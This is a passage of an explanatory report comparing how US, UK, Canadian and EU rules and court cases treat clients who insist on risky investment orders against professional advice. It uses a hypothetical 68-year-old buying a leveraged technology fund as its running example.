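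In June 2025 the SEC withdrew the proposal along with about a dozen others. In its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the SEC did not respond to the arguments for the rule. It said only that it did not intend to adopt the proposals and would have to issue a new one if it changed its mind.

The withdrawal left the older test in place. If the 68-year-old finds the technology fund on a general list of popular funds and buys it, the order is probably the client's own. But if the app tracks what the client reads and sends a message suggesting the fund, the message is a recommendation under the 2001 guidance, and Reg BI applies to it.

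## Orders given against advice

Suppose a broker advises the 68-year-old to put $300,000 into bonds and a broad share fund, but the client orders the tripling technology fund instead. The SEC explained when it adopted Reg BI that the rule covers the broker's advice but not the client's order, which the broker need not refuse. British and Canadian firms may also carry out such an order, but their regulators expect them to do more first.

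### What the client prefers and what the broker recommends

The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* (2022) covers clients who are choosing a type of account, such as a brokerage or an advisory account. If a client asks for one type at the start, the professional should consider that preference but can't recommend the account on that basis alone, because the client may not understand how the accounts differ in cost and services. The professional must still compare the alternatives and recommend an account they reasonably believe is in the client's best interest. If the client then directs them to open a different one, they don't have to refuse.

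A client's wish for an account can justify opening it but not recommending it. A professional who recommends an account is vouching for it, and the client's wanting it is weak evidence that it is the best choice. Opening the account on the client's instruction is only acting on the client's decision.

Likewise, the broker can't tell the client that the technology fund is a good choice just because the client wants it. The broker can say, "I advise against this, but I'll place the order if you still want it." New facts from the client, such as a large pension the broker didn't know about, might justify different advice, but a firmer repetition of the request would not.

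The bulletin gives the staff's views and has no legal force. Reg BI doesn't require brokers to record their reasons for a recommendation, but the staff warned that a firm without such records may struggle to show that it complied. They gave the same warning about accounts that a firm opens against its own advice.

If a client withholds important information, the SEC staff think the professional should generally decline to recommend any account until the client provides it. The client can still choose an account without a recommendation, and Reg BI doesn't apply to that choice. A client who discloses less may therefore end up with less protection.

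If a broker carries out an order against their own advice and has agreed to review the account, they may have to repeat the objection at each review, because silence would count as a recommendation to hold the investment.

### De Kwiatkowski v. Bear Stearns

Clients who lose money on their own decisions sometimes argue that the broker should have warned them more forcefully. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected that argument in *De Kwiatkowski v. Bear, Stearns & Co., Inc.* (2002), where the client had lost $215 million.

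Henryk de Kwiatkowski had founded a business that leased and sold aircraft. He bet on the US dollar with currency futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a currency at a set price on a later date. His broker, Bear Stearns, could trade only on his instructions. When he opened the futures account in 1991, he declared a net worth of more than $100 million and signed several risk warnings. The year before, he had lost nearly $70 million on currencies at another bank. Over about four months in 1992 and 1993, he made $219 million at Bear Stearns.

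Henryk de Kwiatkowski said his broker told him in October 1994 that it was time to buy the dollar again. Within a month he held 65,000 contracts with a face value of $6.5 billion. Bear Stearns required $300 million in collateral, less than 5 percent of the position. A 1 percent fall in the dollar would lose him about $65 million, more than a fifth of that collateral.

By 21 December he had made $228 million. A week later he lost $112 million in a day, and in January he lost $98 million on one day and $70 million on another. He was still $34 million ahead and carried on. On Friday 3 March 1995, after further losses, he considered closing the whole position. Bear Stearns staff advised him to wait because it was hard to sell on a Friday afternoon and the market might improve the following week. The dollar fell when the overseas markets opened on Sunday, and by early Monday he had sold everything.

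A jury found Bear Stearns negligent and awarded its client $111.5 million, to which the trial judge added $53 million in interest. The appeals court reversed the judgment, and the client received nothing.

The court reasoned that when a client controls the account, the broker's duties begin and end with each transaction. The broker must carry out orders competently and give honest and complete information with any recommendation, but ordinarily has no duty to monitor the account or volunteer warnings between trades. Bear Stearns had often advised de Kwiatkowski, sometimes through its chief economist, but this didn't oblige it to continue. Otherwise, a client could recover losses by pointing, with hindsight, to any fact the broker hadn't passed on.

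The court treated the Friday advice as an honest opinion that turned out to be wrong. It also doubted that more warnings would have helped, since de Kwiatkowski already knew the risks after losing $280 million on three days of trading.

The Second Circuit recognized an exception for "special circumstances" that make a client dependent on the broker. Such a client may have impaired faculties, have an unusually close relationship with the broker, or understand so little that the broker controls the account in practice. De Kwiatkowski's wealth, experience and "gluttonous appetite for risk" weighed against applying the exception to him.

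Bear Stearns had mostly encouraged de Kwiatkowski's bet. A client who trades against an explicit warning would seem to have an even weaker claim than he did. But the 68-year-old is much less experienced than de Kwiatkowski, and could fall within the exception if their memory were failing.

Rosen (2002), in *The Kwiatkowski Decision*, argues that the ruling should apply equally to securities and carry weight in most US states. He was not neutral, having written the securities industry's brief supporting Bear Stearns, but the court did draw on cases from many states. Reg BI has since changed some of the duties brokers owe when dealing in securities. If de Kwiatkowski had been trading shares today, it would have covered the advice to hold on Friday, but not his broker's failure to volunteer warnings.

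### Claims of "economic suicide"

In an "economic suicide" claim, the client argues that the broker should have stopped them from ruining themselves. Black and Gross (2003), in *Economic Suicide*, found no judicial support for a duty to refuse unsuitable orders from clients who control their own accounts. They also reviewed more than 100 awards by arbitrators, who decide most disputes between US brokers and their customers, and found that most claims relying only on this theory had failed.

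A 19-year-old student who earned $5.50 an hour claimed that his broker should not have let him trade options. The arbitrator rejected that argument, but the student recovered $6,400 for trades made before the firm had his signed options agreement. Another client argued that his requests had made it clear he was a compulsive gambler, and the arbitrator called his contentions "outrageous". A third client meant to order two options contracts in each of six trades but ordered 200 each time, and lost $113,434. The arbitrators thought a manager should have checked with her, but denied her claim.

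Black and Gross found only one arbitration award clearly based on a duty to stop the client. A divorced woman was investing her settlement to pay for her children's education. She got ideas from an internet chat room and placed her orders by telephone. The brokers who took her calls knew she was often distraught and many of the trades were irrational. She lost more than $150,000, and the arbitrators awarded her $70,000.

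This count depends on how one classifies the awards, and any classification is uncertain because most of the awards Black and Gross reviewed give no reasons. Joel Peterzell, an options trader who lost heavily in the 1987 crash, won almost $150,000 from the broker Dean Witter. The arbitrators held that the firm should have acted once he was on a course "destined to cause financial ruin". Black and Gross attribute the result to the stricter rules for options and to the firm's own compliance manual. That is plausible, but the firm still had to pay for failing to intervene.

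Courts have been somewhat more willing to require a warning. In *Beckstrom v. Parnell* (1998), a Louisiana court held a broker liable to an elderly client who had recently suffered a stroke. The client had researched the mutual funds himself and come up with the idea of switching between them. But the broker knew about his condition and should have warned him explicitly, in writing, of the high costs. A California court said in 1968 that a broker who has given the necessary warning may carry out the client's orders.

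Refusing an order also carries legal risk. At least one court upheld a verdict against a broker who had refused a trade as unsuitable. Some arbitrators have reached similar results, while others have sided with firms that refused. A firm that wants to turn down unwise orders would be safer reserving that right in the account agreement.

A common argument against a duty to stop clients is that they would keep their winnings and sue over their losses. Suppose a client has an equal chance of winning or losing $130,000. The bet earns nothing on average, but it would earn an average of $65,000 if the client could recover every loss from the broker. The argument is strong for someone like de Kwiatkowski but weaker for the divorced woman, who didn't understand what she was doing and was hardly exploiting a legal guarantee.

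Supporters of a stronger duty compare the broker to a bartender who must stop serving a drunk customer. Black and Gross object that the harm from a bad trade is less obvious than the harm from drinking. A broker who refused to sell the client the technology fund in June 2025, for example, would have kept the client out of a 162 percent gain. Black and Gross favor a broader duty to warn clients who begin a risky strategy, but reject any duty to monitor or stop them.

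### Britain's insistent clients

British advisers have a more definite process to follow. The FCA's *COBS 9.5A Additional guidance for firms with insistent clients* (2018) applies when a firm has made a personal recommendation, the client decides on a different transaction, and the client wants the firm to arrange it. A firm that goes ahead should:

1. Tell the client that it has not recommended the transaction, and explain how the transaction departs from its advice.
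2. Explain the risks and its reasons for not recommending the transaction.
3. Obtain the client's acknowledgment that the transaction goes against the advice and that the client requested it. Where possible, this should be in the client's own words.
4. Keep a record of the advice, the process, the communications and the acknowledgment.

These steps are guidance on how to comply with binding rules, including the duty to act in the client's best interests. The firm's original advice must still be suitable, and an acknowledgment doesn't make up for a careless recommendation.

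A firm may also advise an insistent client on how to carry out the plan it opposed. For example, an adviser might recommend against leaving a pension scheme and then, when the client insists, recommend investments for the money. The FCA expects the firm to make clear that the second recommendation is separate from the first and does not change it.

### Leaving a guaranteed pension

Many insistent clients have wanted to leave a defined-benefit pension, an employer's scheme that promises an income for life. The member exchanges that income for a sum in a personal pension and takes on the risk that the money will run out.

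Suppose a 60-year-old client can receive £12,000 a year, rising with inflation, or transfer £300,000. If the £300,000 only kept pace with inflation, it would pay the same income until it ran out when the client was 85. The transfer could make sense for a client in poor health who wants to leave money to their family, but it would be much harder to justify for a healthy client with no other income.

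British law requires members of defined benefit pension schemes to take independent professional advice before transferring benefits worth more than £30,000 to a defined contribution scheme, but they don't have to follow it. The scheme's trustees must check that the member received advice, whatever the adviser recommended. The FCA also allows a shorter service called abridged advice, in which the adviser can recommend staying in the scheme but not leaving it. Abridged advice doesn't satisfy the legal requirement, so a client determined to leave must pay for full advice, even if they expect to reject it.

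A client who decides to transfer a pension against advice may still be unable to do so. According to WealthBriefing, many pension providers will not accept a transfer unless the adviser has recommended it. If enough providers do this, an adviser who recommends against a transfer can in practice block it, although the law only requires the client to receive the advice.

Many advisers also refuse to act for insistent clients. Ellis reported in *FCA outlines five steps for handling insistent clients* that the regulator knew of this reluctance and hoped its guidance would increase advisers' confidence. The reluctance is understandable because an adviser might earn a few thousand pounds for arranging a £300,000 transfer and later face a claim for much of that sum. The client could complain that the adviser had not explained the risks or had encouraged them to insist. A signed acknowledgment helps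 the adviser's defense but doesn't prevent a complaint.

Refusal doesn't necessarily protect the client, who may go elsewhere. Sheriar Bradbury, who ran an advice firm, warned in Professional Adviser that specialist firms might start approving transfers that other advisers had turned down. If those firms failed, claims would fall on the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which other advisers help to fund, so those who had refused the transfers could lose the business and still pay part of the compensation.

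### Canada's rule on unsuitable instructions

Canada's rule is stricter because it can apply to a client's instruction even when the firm has given no advice. The rule is part of National Instrument 31-103, which governs securities dealers and advisers, and took its current form at the end of 2021. If a firm considers an instruction unsuitable, it must tell the client why, recommend a suitable alternative, and obtain recorded confirmation that the client still wants to proceed. Discount brokers that only execute orders do not have to assess suitability.

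The Canadian Securities Administrators' *Client Focused Reforms Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) sets out staff's view that marking the order as unsolicited is not enough to satisfy the rule. The firm must advise the client against the order in good time, and has no obligation to accept it.

The firm also needs to know enough about the client to recommend an alternative. If the 68-year-old won't discuss savings held elsewhere, the firm must decide whether it can still assess suitability or should decline the business. A US broker in the same position could stop making recommendations and take the order.

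The three approaches compare as follows:

| | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the process | Reg BI sets no process for the order | The client departs from the firm's recommendation | The firm considers the instruction unsuitable |
| Explaining the objection | Good practice, and occasionally required by courts | Expected under guidance | Required |
| Recommending an alternative | Not required | The firm's original advice already does this | Required |
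| Client's confirmation | Good practice | Expected, in the client's own words where possible | Required, and the firm must record it |
| Carrying out the order | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed after these steps |
| Refusing the order | Usually allowed, with some legal risk | Allowed | Allowed |

If the 68-year-old rejects a US broker's advice and orders $300,000 of the technology fund, the broker can place the order immediately. A careful broker would first repeat the objection and write down the client's answer.

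If a client asked a British adviser for a similar fund, the adviser would explain that after a fall like the one between July and November 2026, the client would have to cut withdrawals from $25,000 to about $18,500 a year to keep them at 5 percent of the savings. The adviser would also ask the client to acknowledge in writing that the purchase went against the advice.

A Canadian firm would give a similar explanation and recommend something else, perhaps $15,000 in the fund and the rest in bonds and a broad share fund. It would have to do this even if the client had called only to place the order. Neither the British guidance nor Reg BI would apply to such a call, because the firm would have made no recommendation. In all three countries, a client who persists can still put $300,000 in the fund.

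### Whom the signature protects

Black and Gross suspect that brokers benefit most from written warnings, because they can use the warnings as a defense. Courts have generally accepted even standard wording as adequate. But a signature doesn't show that the client understood the warning, or even read it. In one case, a medical student bought technology shares with his tuition money and a loan from his broker. He had signed the loan agreement but said he never read the form explaining the risks. Arbitrators awarded him $40,000 without giving reasons, so it is unclear whether the unread warning affected their decision.

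A written acknowledgment is more useful when the client composes it. The 68-year-old could sign "I understand that leveraged funds are high-risk" without knowing about the daily reset. If asked to explain the decision in their own words, they might write that the fund will recover as soon as the index does, and the adviser could correct the mistake before placing the order. If the adviser dictates the text, the adviser loses this chance to discover the misunderstanding.

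Black and Gross also suggest that someone other than the client's usual broker should discuss the risks with the client. The usual broker may want the commission or fear losing the account. A compliance officer has less reason to hurry the conversation, although they too work for the firm.

A firm that promises to give such warnings may create evidence against itself. Dean Witter's compliance materials told brokers to advise clients against unsuitable investments and to make a note if a client insisted. The arbitrators in Peterzell's case used the firm's policies to decide what care it owed him. In de Kwiatkowski's case, the Second Circuit refused to turn internal rules into legal duties because doing so would discourage firms from adopting higher standards. However, the court's approach also gives firms less reason to follow the procedures they adopt.

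Firms could test whether their warnings help clients by recording how many clients cancel or reduce their orders after a warning. If almost everyone signs and proceeds, the warnings may do little except help the firm defend itself. But most of those clients may also have understood the risk and wanted to take it, so the firm would need to ask them what they thought they were buying.

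## Checks on trades nobody recommended

Clients who take no advice still face some limits. In the European Union, a broker that only takes orders must often test whether the client understands the product, and regulators expect the broker to track how many clients trade despite a warning. Other limits depend on the client's money or borrowing, or on whether someone else may be directing the order.

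### Three levels of protection in Europe

The EU's main law on investment services, known as MiFID II, sets a different check for each kind of service. The UK kept the same structure after leaving the EU. Article 25 of the law, which ESMA (the European Securities and Markets Authority) reproduces in its online rulebook, has three levels:

| | Suitability | Appropriateness | Execution-only |
|---|---|---|---|
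| Service | Advice or portfolio management | Orders for complex products without advice | Orders for simple products without advice |
| What the firm asks about | Knowledge, experience, finances, ability to bear losses, goals and risk tolerance | Knowledge and experience | Nothing |
| If the product doesn't fit | The firm must not recommend it | The firm warns the client | The firm has no duty to find out |

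Simple products include listed company shares, ordinary bonds and most funds that meet the EU's standard rules for public sale. A bond is complex if it contains a derivative or if its structure makes the risk hard to understand.

A firm can skip the knowledge test only if the client initiated the order and the firm has clearly told them it won't check whether the product is appropriate. The exemption generally doesn't apply if the firm lends the client money for the trade. It also doesn't apply if the client is responding to a personalized message from the firm, according to ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II appropriateness and execution-only requirements* (2022). In the United States, such a message matters only if it amounts to a recommendation.

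The tripling technology fund would count as complex because it is an American fund that doesn't follow the EU's standard rules. EU brokers usually can't sell it to retail clients, since few American funds publish the information document that EU law requires. A European client would more likely buy a debt security that triples the daily return of a similar index. That security is also complex, because it contains a derivative.

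### Why the test covers understanding and not need

ESMA tells firms to consider only the client's knowledge and experience when they assess appropriateness, and to avoid implying that they have considered the client's finances or goals. Otherwise, a client who has filled in a form about income and savings might assume that someone has checked whether they can afford the purchase.

Firms shouldn't ask clients to rate their own understanding, because people tend to overestimate it. The guidelines suggest multiple-choice questions with right answers and an "I don't know" option. For the technology fund, a firm might ask whether the fund recovers fully when the index falls one day and returns to its starting level the next, which it doesn't. Firms can limit retakes or change the questions so that clients don't find the answers by trial and error.

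The 68-year-old could pass this test and still be unable to afford the loss, while a millionaire who wants to put $1,000 into the fund could fail it. This makes sense if the purpose is to help clients make their own decisions, even bad ones, because a client who misunderstands the fund isn't really choosing the risk. Testing for need would also be less practical, since the firm would have to examine the client's finances and form an opinion about each order, which is the work that advisers charge for.

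If the client fails the appropriateness test, the firm must tell them that the product is not appropriate for them. If the client won't answer the questions, the firm must say that it can't tell whether the product is appropriate. ESMA considers the wording "may not be appropriate" too vague, and says firms must not encourage clients to ignore the warning.

MiFID II doesn't prohibit the client from going ahead after a warning. As good practice, ESMA suggests that firms decide in advance when they would refuse a trade, for instance if the product is very risky or is the firm's own. If another person represents the client, the firm should test the representative's knowledge rather than the client's, but ESMA's guidelines don't cover representatives that are AI agents.

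A proposed EU directive would have let firms proceed after a failed or impossible assessment only if the client expressly asked them to, according to Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026). The European Parliament rejected it in November 2026 by 300 votes to 286, Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kapitalmärkte* reports. Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, blames lobbying by fund managers, who opposed other parts of the package. But most of the opposition came from parties on the left, and a leading Social Democrat complained that the directive did not ban commissions. The member states had yet to vote, so the existing rules remain in place.

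The UK is stricter about some high-risk investments, including cryptoassets. A client buying from a firm for the first time must wait at least 24 hours before placing an order in response to its offer. The firm also can't complete a purchase for a client who fails the appropriateness test.

### Permission to trade options

The United States has no general appropriateness test, but brokers must approve a customer's account before accepting orders for options. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a set price until a certain date. The buyer can lose everything they paid for it. Someone who sells an option to buy shares they don't own can lose far more, because the share price could rise without limit.

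FINRA requires brokers to seek information about a customer's finances, objectives and experience before deciding whether to allow options trading, even if the customer is self-directed. Many brokers approve customers for different levels of risk, so someone may be allowed to sell options on shares they own but not on shares they don't. Unlike a European firm's knowledge test, this approval depends partly on what the customer can afford, and a customer who fails can't accept a warning and continue.

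In June 2021 FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution, then the largest financial penalty in FINRA's history. Part of the case concerned how Robinhood approved customers for options trading. It relied on algorithms it called "option account approval bots", with little oversight by its managers. The system was meant to check customers' experience and risk tolerance, and was almost fully automated, according to Faegre Drinker.

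FINRA found that Robinhood's bots often approved customers based on inconsistent or illogical information. Thousands of the approved customers did not meet the firm's own criteria or had accounts with warning signs. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the findings.

A program can easily flag a 19-year-old who claims ten years of experience with options, so automation alone doesn't explain the failure. Under ESMA's guidelines, European firms should build such consistency checks into their automated tests. If nobody follows up on contradictory answers, customers can get approved just by guessing what to write.

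The restitution also did little for people whom Robinhood should not have approved. More than $7 million went to customers harmed by misleading information, such as incorrect account balances, and more than $5 million to those affected by outages. Together, these payments made up nearly all of the total.

The 68-year-old wouldn't need options approval to buy the technology fund, even though the fund uses derivatives to triple the index's return. In 2019 the SEC proposed a similar approval process for retail clients who wanted to buy leveraged funds, but it dropped the idea the following year.

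### Day trading after June 2026

For almost 25 years, American brokers also had to restrict frequent day trading in small margin accounts, which let customers borrow from the broker. A day trade means buying and selling the same security on the same day. Charles Schwab's *SEC Approves Scrapping $25,000 Day Trader Minimum* (2026) explains that four or more day trades within five business days usually made someone a "pattern day trader", who had to keep at least $25,000 in the account.

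FINRA (2026) abolished both the label and the minimum on 4 June. Brokers have until 20 October 2027 to make the change, so some customers may still face the old rules.

The new rule requires customers to make up the largest shortfall in their collateral during the day as promptly as possible. Suppose a customer with $10,000 in a margin account buys $48,000 of shares in the morning and sells them at the same price before the market closes. FINRA's usual minimum is 25 percent of the shares' value, or $12,000, so the customer was $2,000 short and must make up that amount even though the shares have been sold.

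If a customer makes a habit of not covering shortfalls and one remains after five business days, the broker must stop them from increasing their borrowing or short positions for 90 days or until they cover it. Shortfalls of no more than $1,000 or 5 percent of the account's equity, whichever is less, don't count toward a habit. Brokers may block trades that would create a shortfall, but they don't have to monitor accounts in real time.

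The old minimum was a crude test of wealth. However well either understood the risks, it let a customer with $26,000 day trade freely and stopped one with $24,000. It also gave that customer a reason to put another $1,000 at risk. The new rule better measures whether an account can support its borrowing, but it mainly protects the broker from unpaid debts. Customers with small accounts can now lose money more easily through frequent trading.

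FINRA says the change gives customers more freedom. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Approves Plan Removing Day-Trading Limit for Investors* (2026) reports that retail brokers welcomed it. Neither the old rule nor the new one would affect the 68-year-old, who plans to pay for the fund in full and hold it.

### Limits on leverage

Some products lose money for so many clients that European regulators have restricted the products themselves. One is the contract for difference (CFD), in which the client receives the change in an asset's price between the contract's opening and closing, or pays it if the price moves the wrong way. The client deposits only a fraction of the asset's value. With leverage of 30:1, a €1,000 deposit supports a €30,000 position, so a move of about 3.3 percent against the client can wipe out the deposit.

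In 2018 ESMA reported that between 74 and 89 percent of retail CFD accounts typically lost money, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per client. Some providers offered leverage of several hundred to one. From August that year, ESMA capped it for retail clients:

| Asset | Maximum leverage |
|---|---|
| Major currency pairs | 30:1 |
| Other currency pairs, gold and major share indices | 20:1 |
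| Other commodities and share indices | 10:1 |
| Individual shares | 5:1 |
| Cryptocurrencies | 2:1 |

Providers also have to close a client's positions when the account falls to half the required deposit, and clients can't lose more than they have in the account. Advertisements must state what percentage of the provider's retail accounts lose money. National regulators, including the UK's, replaced ESMA's temporary measures with similar permanent rules in 2019.

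Providers still commonly warn that 60 to 80 percent of accounts lose money. This rate isn't surprising, because a cap limits how quickly clients can lose a deposit but doesn't help them predict prices. The size of clients' losses would therefore be a better measure of whether the caps work than the share of accounts that lose money.

Suppose the 68-year-old lived in Europe and wanted $900,000 of exposure, the same initial amount as $300,000 in the tripling fund would provide. The leverage limit for a narrower technology index is 10:1, so the client could get that exposure with a $90,000 CFD deposit. If the index then fell 5 percent, the client would lose $45,000 and the provider would have to close the position. The $300,000 fund holding would also lose about $45,000, but the client could keep it. The leverage limit doesn't stop the client from using most of their savings for deposits.

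Clients can ask to be treated as "professional" clients, which exempts them from the caps. To qualify, they must pass an assessment of their expertise and meet two of three conditions: frequent large trades, a portfolio above €500,000, and relevant work experience in finance.

In 2020 the US SEC also limited leveraged funds, adopting a rule that generally restricted new ones to about twice the risk of their index. The rule exempted existing triple-leveraged funds, so clients could still buy them even though companies could generally no longer launch new ones.

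### What a British broker owes without giving advice

Since July 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has required firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The duty covers products, prices, communications and customer support, and it applies even to firms that only carry out orders.

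It doesn't turn these firms into advisers. A broker doesn't have to examine each customer's savings, refuse a risky order, or protect customers from risks it reasonably believes they understood and accepted. But it does have to consider whom a product is meant for and whether those customers understand what the broker tells them. If many buyers of a leveraged product thought "daily" referred to how often the firm updated the price, the broker would need to explain the product better.

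The duty also covers the design of an app. A British broker would struggle to justify notifications like Robinhood's, because the FCA can ask whether a message causes foreseeable harm even if it isn't a recommendation. But the duty requires firms to act to deliver "good outcomes", a standard almost as open-ended as "best interest".

### When someone may be exploiting the client

FINRA requires brokers to make a reasonable effort to get the name of a trusted contact, such as a daughter or friend, for each retail account, though the client may refuse to give one. If the broker suspects exploitation or can't reach the client, it can call the contact and ask about the client's health or whether someone has legal authority to act for the client. The trusted contact can't place or veto trades.

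A separate FINRA rule lets brokers place temporary holds on the accounts of clients aged 65 or over, and of younger adults whose impairments leave them unable to protect their own interests. The broker must reasonably believe that someone is financially exploiting the client, such as by deception or undue influence. The rule first covered only withdrawals of money and securities, but since 2022 it has also covered trades.

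The first hold can last up to 15 business days while the broker investigates. The broker can extend it by 10 business days if the review supports its suspicion, and by another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state authority or court. The rule protects brokers who use a hold but doesn't require them to use one.

At 68, the client is old enough for the rule to apply, but the broker can't use it to hold the order just because putting $300,000 in the technology fund is a bad idea. The broker would have much better grounds if the client said that someone they had met online had chosen the fund and wanted them to keep the purchase secret. The hold would give the broker time to find out who was behind the order, although the client might miss a gain while waiting.

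### Philipp v Barclays

Fraudsters often persuade victims to order the payment themselves. In 2018 a caller who claimed to be helping the FCA and the police with an investigation convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband that their savings were in danger. Barclays sent £700,000 in two payments to accounts in the United Arab Emirates on Philipp's instructions, and the couple lost the money.

Philipp argued that Barclays should have recognized the signs of fraud and delayed the payments. She relied on a line of cases in which banks had to refuse suspicious instructions. In July 2023, the UK Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, but let her pursue a claim that the bank had been too slow in trying to recover the money.

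The court held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's valid instructions promptly. It isn't the bank's job to decide whether a payment is wise. The earlier cases were different because someone else had given the instruction on the customer's behalf. An agent has no authority to defraud the person they represent, so if a bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that an agent is doing so, it must make inquiries before paying. Philipp had given the instructions herself, so there was no doubt about what the customer had told the bank to do.

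In one of the earlier cases, the brokerage Daiwa Capital Markets Europe held money for a company, Singularis, and paid out about $204 million on instructions arranged by the man who controlled it, despite obvious signs that he was stealing from the company. In 2019 the Supreme Court held Daiwa liable. The man had formal authority, but Daiwa had good reason to doubt that he was using it for the company.

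The distinction is clear and keeps banks from having to judge every payment, but it can produce odd results. Barclays might have had to stop Philipp's payments if a dishonest accountant had ordered them, but it had no duty to do so when a fraudster deceived her into ordering them herself. The court thought that protecting such victims was a matter for regulators and Parliament. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to reimburse victims of this type of fraud up to £85,000, but only for payments within the UK, so the scheme would not have covered hers.

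### Protecting a decision or overriding it

These limits differ in how much they leave to the client:

| Limit | What it checks or restricts | Whether the client can proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness test | Understanding | Usually, after any warning |
| Options approval | Finances, goals and experience | Only if the broker approves |
| Intraday margin rule | Collateral for borrowing | Yes, with enough collateral |
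| CFD leverage cap | Amount of leverage | Only up to the cap |
| Consumer Duty | The firm's conduct | Usually |
| Temporary hold | Suspected exploitation | Not during the hold |
| Rule in *Philipp* | Possible fraud by an agent | Yes, if the instruction is the client's own |

The appropriateness test protects the client's decision by making a misunderstanding less likely. A leverage cap overrides the decision, because even a retail client who fully understands 100:1 leverage can't have it. Options approval can do either. A broker who refuses someone who doesn't know what an option is protects them from a mistake, but a broker who refuses an experienced trader with little money overrides the trader's judgment.

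A temporary hold overrides the client's order for a few weeks to find out whether it reflects a free decision. In Philipp, the client's instructions were genuine, but she gave them because she believed a lie. A test of her investment knowledge would not have exposed the lie, but a few days' delay and a call to someone she trusted might have.

Almost none of these limits applies to the 68-year-old buying the fund with their own cash through an American app, because the purchase involves no options account, margin loan or CFD. In Europe, a broker selling a similar product would test the client's knowledge, and a client who passed could buy it without a warning. Neither broker would have to ask whether the client could live on the remaining $200,000.

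The result could change if someone else placed the order. Suppose the client's nephew had authority to trade in the account and ordered $300,000 of the fund. The order would be just as risky, but the broker would have good reason to call the client before buying anything if it knew that the nephew had recently tried to move the client's money into his own account.

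## Should the law restrain advice but leave orders free?

In the United States, Britain and the European Union, the law limits what professionals may recommend and then lets clients order almost anything. Courts and regulators usually defend this arrangement piece by piece, but their reasons fit together into one argument:

1. Advice carries influence and conflicts of interest that a client's own order does not.
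2. Clients know their own goals best.
3. Adults may take risks with their own money.
4. Whoever makes a decision should bear the result.

Therefore the law should restrain advice, and firms should carry out orders.

### Influence and conflicts of interest

Advisers influence their clients. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) covers 3,276 Canadian advisers and 488,263 clients from 1999 to 2013. The advisers sold mutual funds through two firms and had to make suitable recommendations, but they owed no fiduciary duty.

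In a 2016 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues found that the adviser's identity predicted a client's trading habits better than the client's age, income, risk tolerance and financial knowledge. Clients' own characteristics explained 1 percent of the variation in return chasing, which means buying funds that have recently done well. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 16.5 percent. Like-minded people might choose the same adviser, so the researchers also looked at clients who had to switch because their adviser had died or retired, and confirmed that advisers affect what their clients do.

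The same study gives less support to the worry about conflicts of interest. The advisers invested their own money much as they invested their clients'. Their own funds charged an average of 2.43 percent a year, compared with 2.36 percent for their clients' funds, and both groups trailed passive benchmarks by about 3 percent a year after fees. Advisers who left the industry kept chasing returns and buying expensive funds, which suggests they had not held such funds only to impress clients.

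Most of these advisers seem to have believed their own bad advice. Linnainmaa and colleagues don't rule out conflicts of interest, which may matter more for other advisers and in other countries. One of the researchers received funding for the work from Canadian financial firms, and the finding suits the industry. But if the finding is right, a duty of loyalty won't help much, because these advisers already treated clients as they treated themselves. A duty of care would help more. Reg BI, for instance, makes a broker consider cost even if the broker sincerely prefers an expensive fund.

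So there is a case for restraining advice whether or not the adviser is honest. Orders may raise the same problems, because firms that only carry them out also profit from them and, like Robinhood, can encourage customers to trade without recommending a particular share.

A defender of the present rules can reply that such a firm has a reason to want more trades but little reason to prefer a bad fund to a good one, and that nobody has told the client the purchase suits them. This is a good answer when the 68-year-old opens an app already intending to buy the tripling technology fund, but not when a notification from the app gave the client the idea. The remedy for that would be to regulate notifications, as the SEC proposed to do before dropping the plan, rather than to require firms to refuse orders.

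### Knowing the goal but not the means

A broker can't know without asking whether the 68-year-old hopes to leave money to a grandchild. But clients who know exactly what they want can still be wrong about how to get it.

Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, examined 66,465 households with accounts at a large US discount broker from 1991 to 1996. Discount brokers charged less than traditional ones and generally gave no advice, so these investors mostly chose their own trades.

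| | Annual return | $100,000 after six years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| US share market | 17.9% | $268,600 |
| Average household | 16.4% | $248,700 |
| Most active traders | 11.4% | $191,100 |

The most active traders did badly mainly because of trading costs, not because they picked terrible shares. Before costs, they earned nearly as much as people who rarely traded, according to the study text in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Individual investors are overconfident, trade too much, and are anti-momentum*. After costs, the infrequent traders earned 18.5 percent a year. Barber and Odean suggest that overconfidence explains why people traded so much for so little gain.

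Since many brokers have stopped charging commissions, the same amount of trading would cost less today, but it might still do harm. Odean and Barber report in *Overconfident* that the shares investors bought did worse over the following year than the shares they sold, by more than two percent on average. Removing commissions doesn't prevent those losses. In Europe, most retail accounts that trade contracts for difference lose money, even with caps on leverage.

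A defender can correctly answer that none of this concerns goals, but that answer makes the claim much narrower. If clients are experts only on what they want, a firm that knows more about products may have something useful to tell them.

The stronger answer is that professionals are not reliably better at choosing the means. The Canadian advisers' clients trailed passive benchmarks by about 3 percent a year, while the average household at the discount broker trailed the market by 1.5 percentage points. The comparison is rough, because the studies cover different countries and periods and only the Canadian figure adjusts for risk. But it gives little reason to think the average household would have done better by handing its decisions to an adviser.

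Some of the most active traders may have enjoyed trading enough to pay for it, as other people pay for golf. Their returns trailed the market's by 6.5 percentage points a year, or $6,500 on $100,000. That could be a reasonable price for a hobby if the trader knows they are paying it, but an overconfident trader expects to make money.

### When other people bear the loss

Adults can spend $300,000 on a boat or give it to a stranger, and the boat dealer doesn't have to ask whether they can afford it. It seems odd to allow that but stop them from investing the money in the technology fund, which at least gives them a chance of ending up richer.

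However, losing the money often affects other people too. If the 68-year-old lost most of the $500,000, a spouse might have to go back to work, children might have to help with the bills, and taxpayers might have to pay for care. Many lawful choices have similar effects, including retiring early and buying the boat. The law rarely forbids them, though it sometimes requires a pause. Britain, for example, makes people take advice before giving up a valuable guaranteed pension but lets them ignore the advice.

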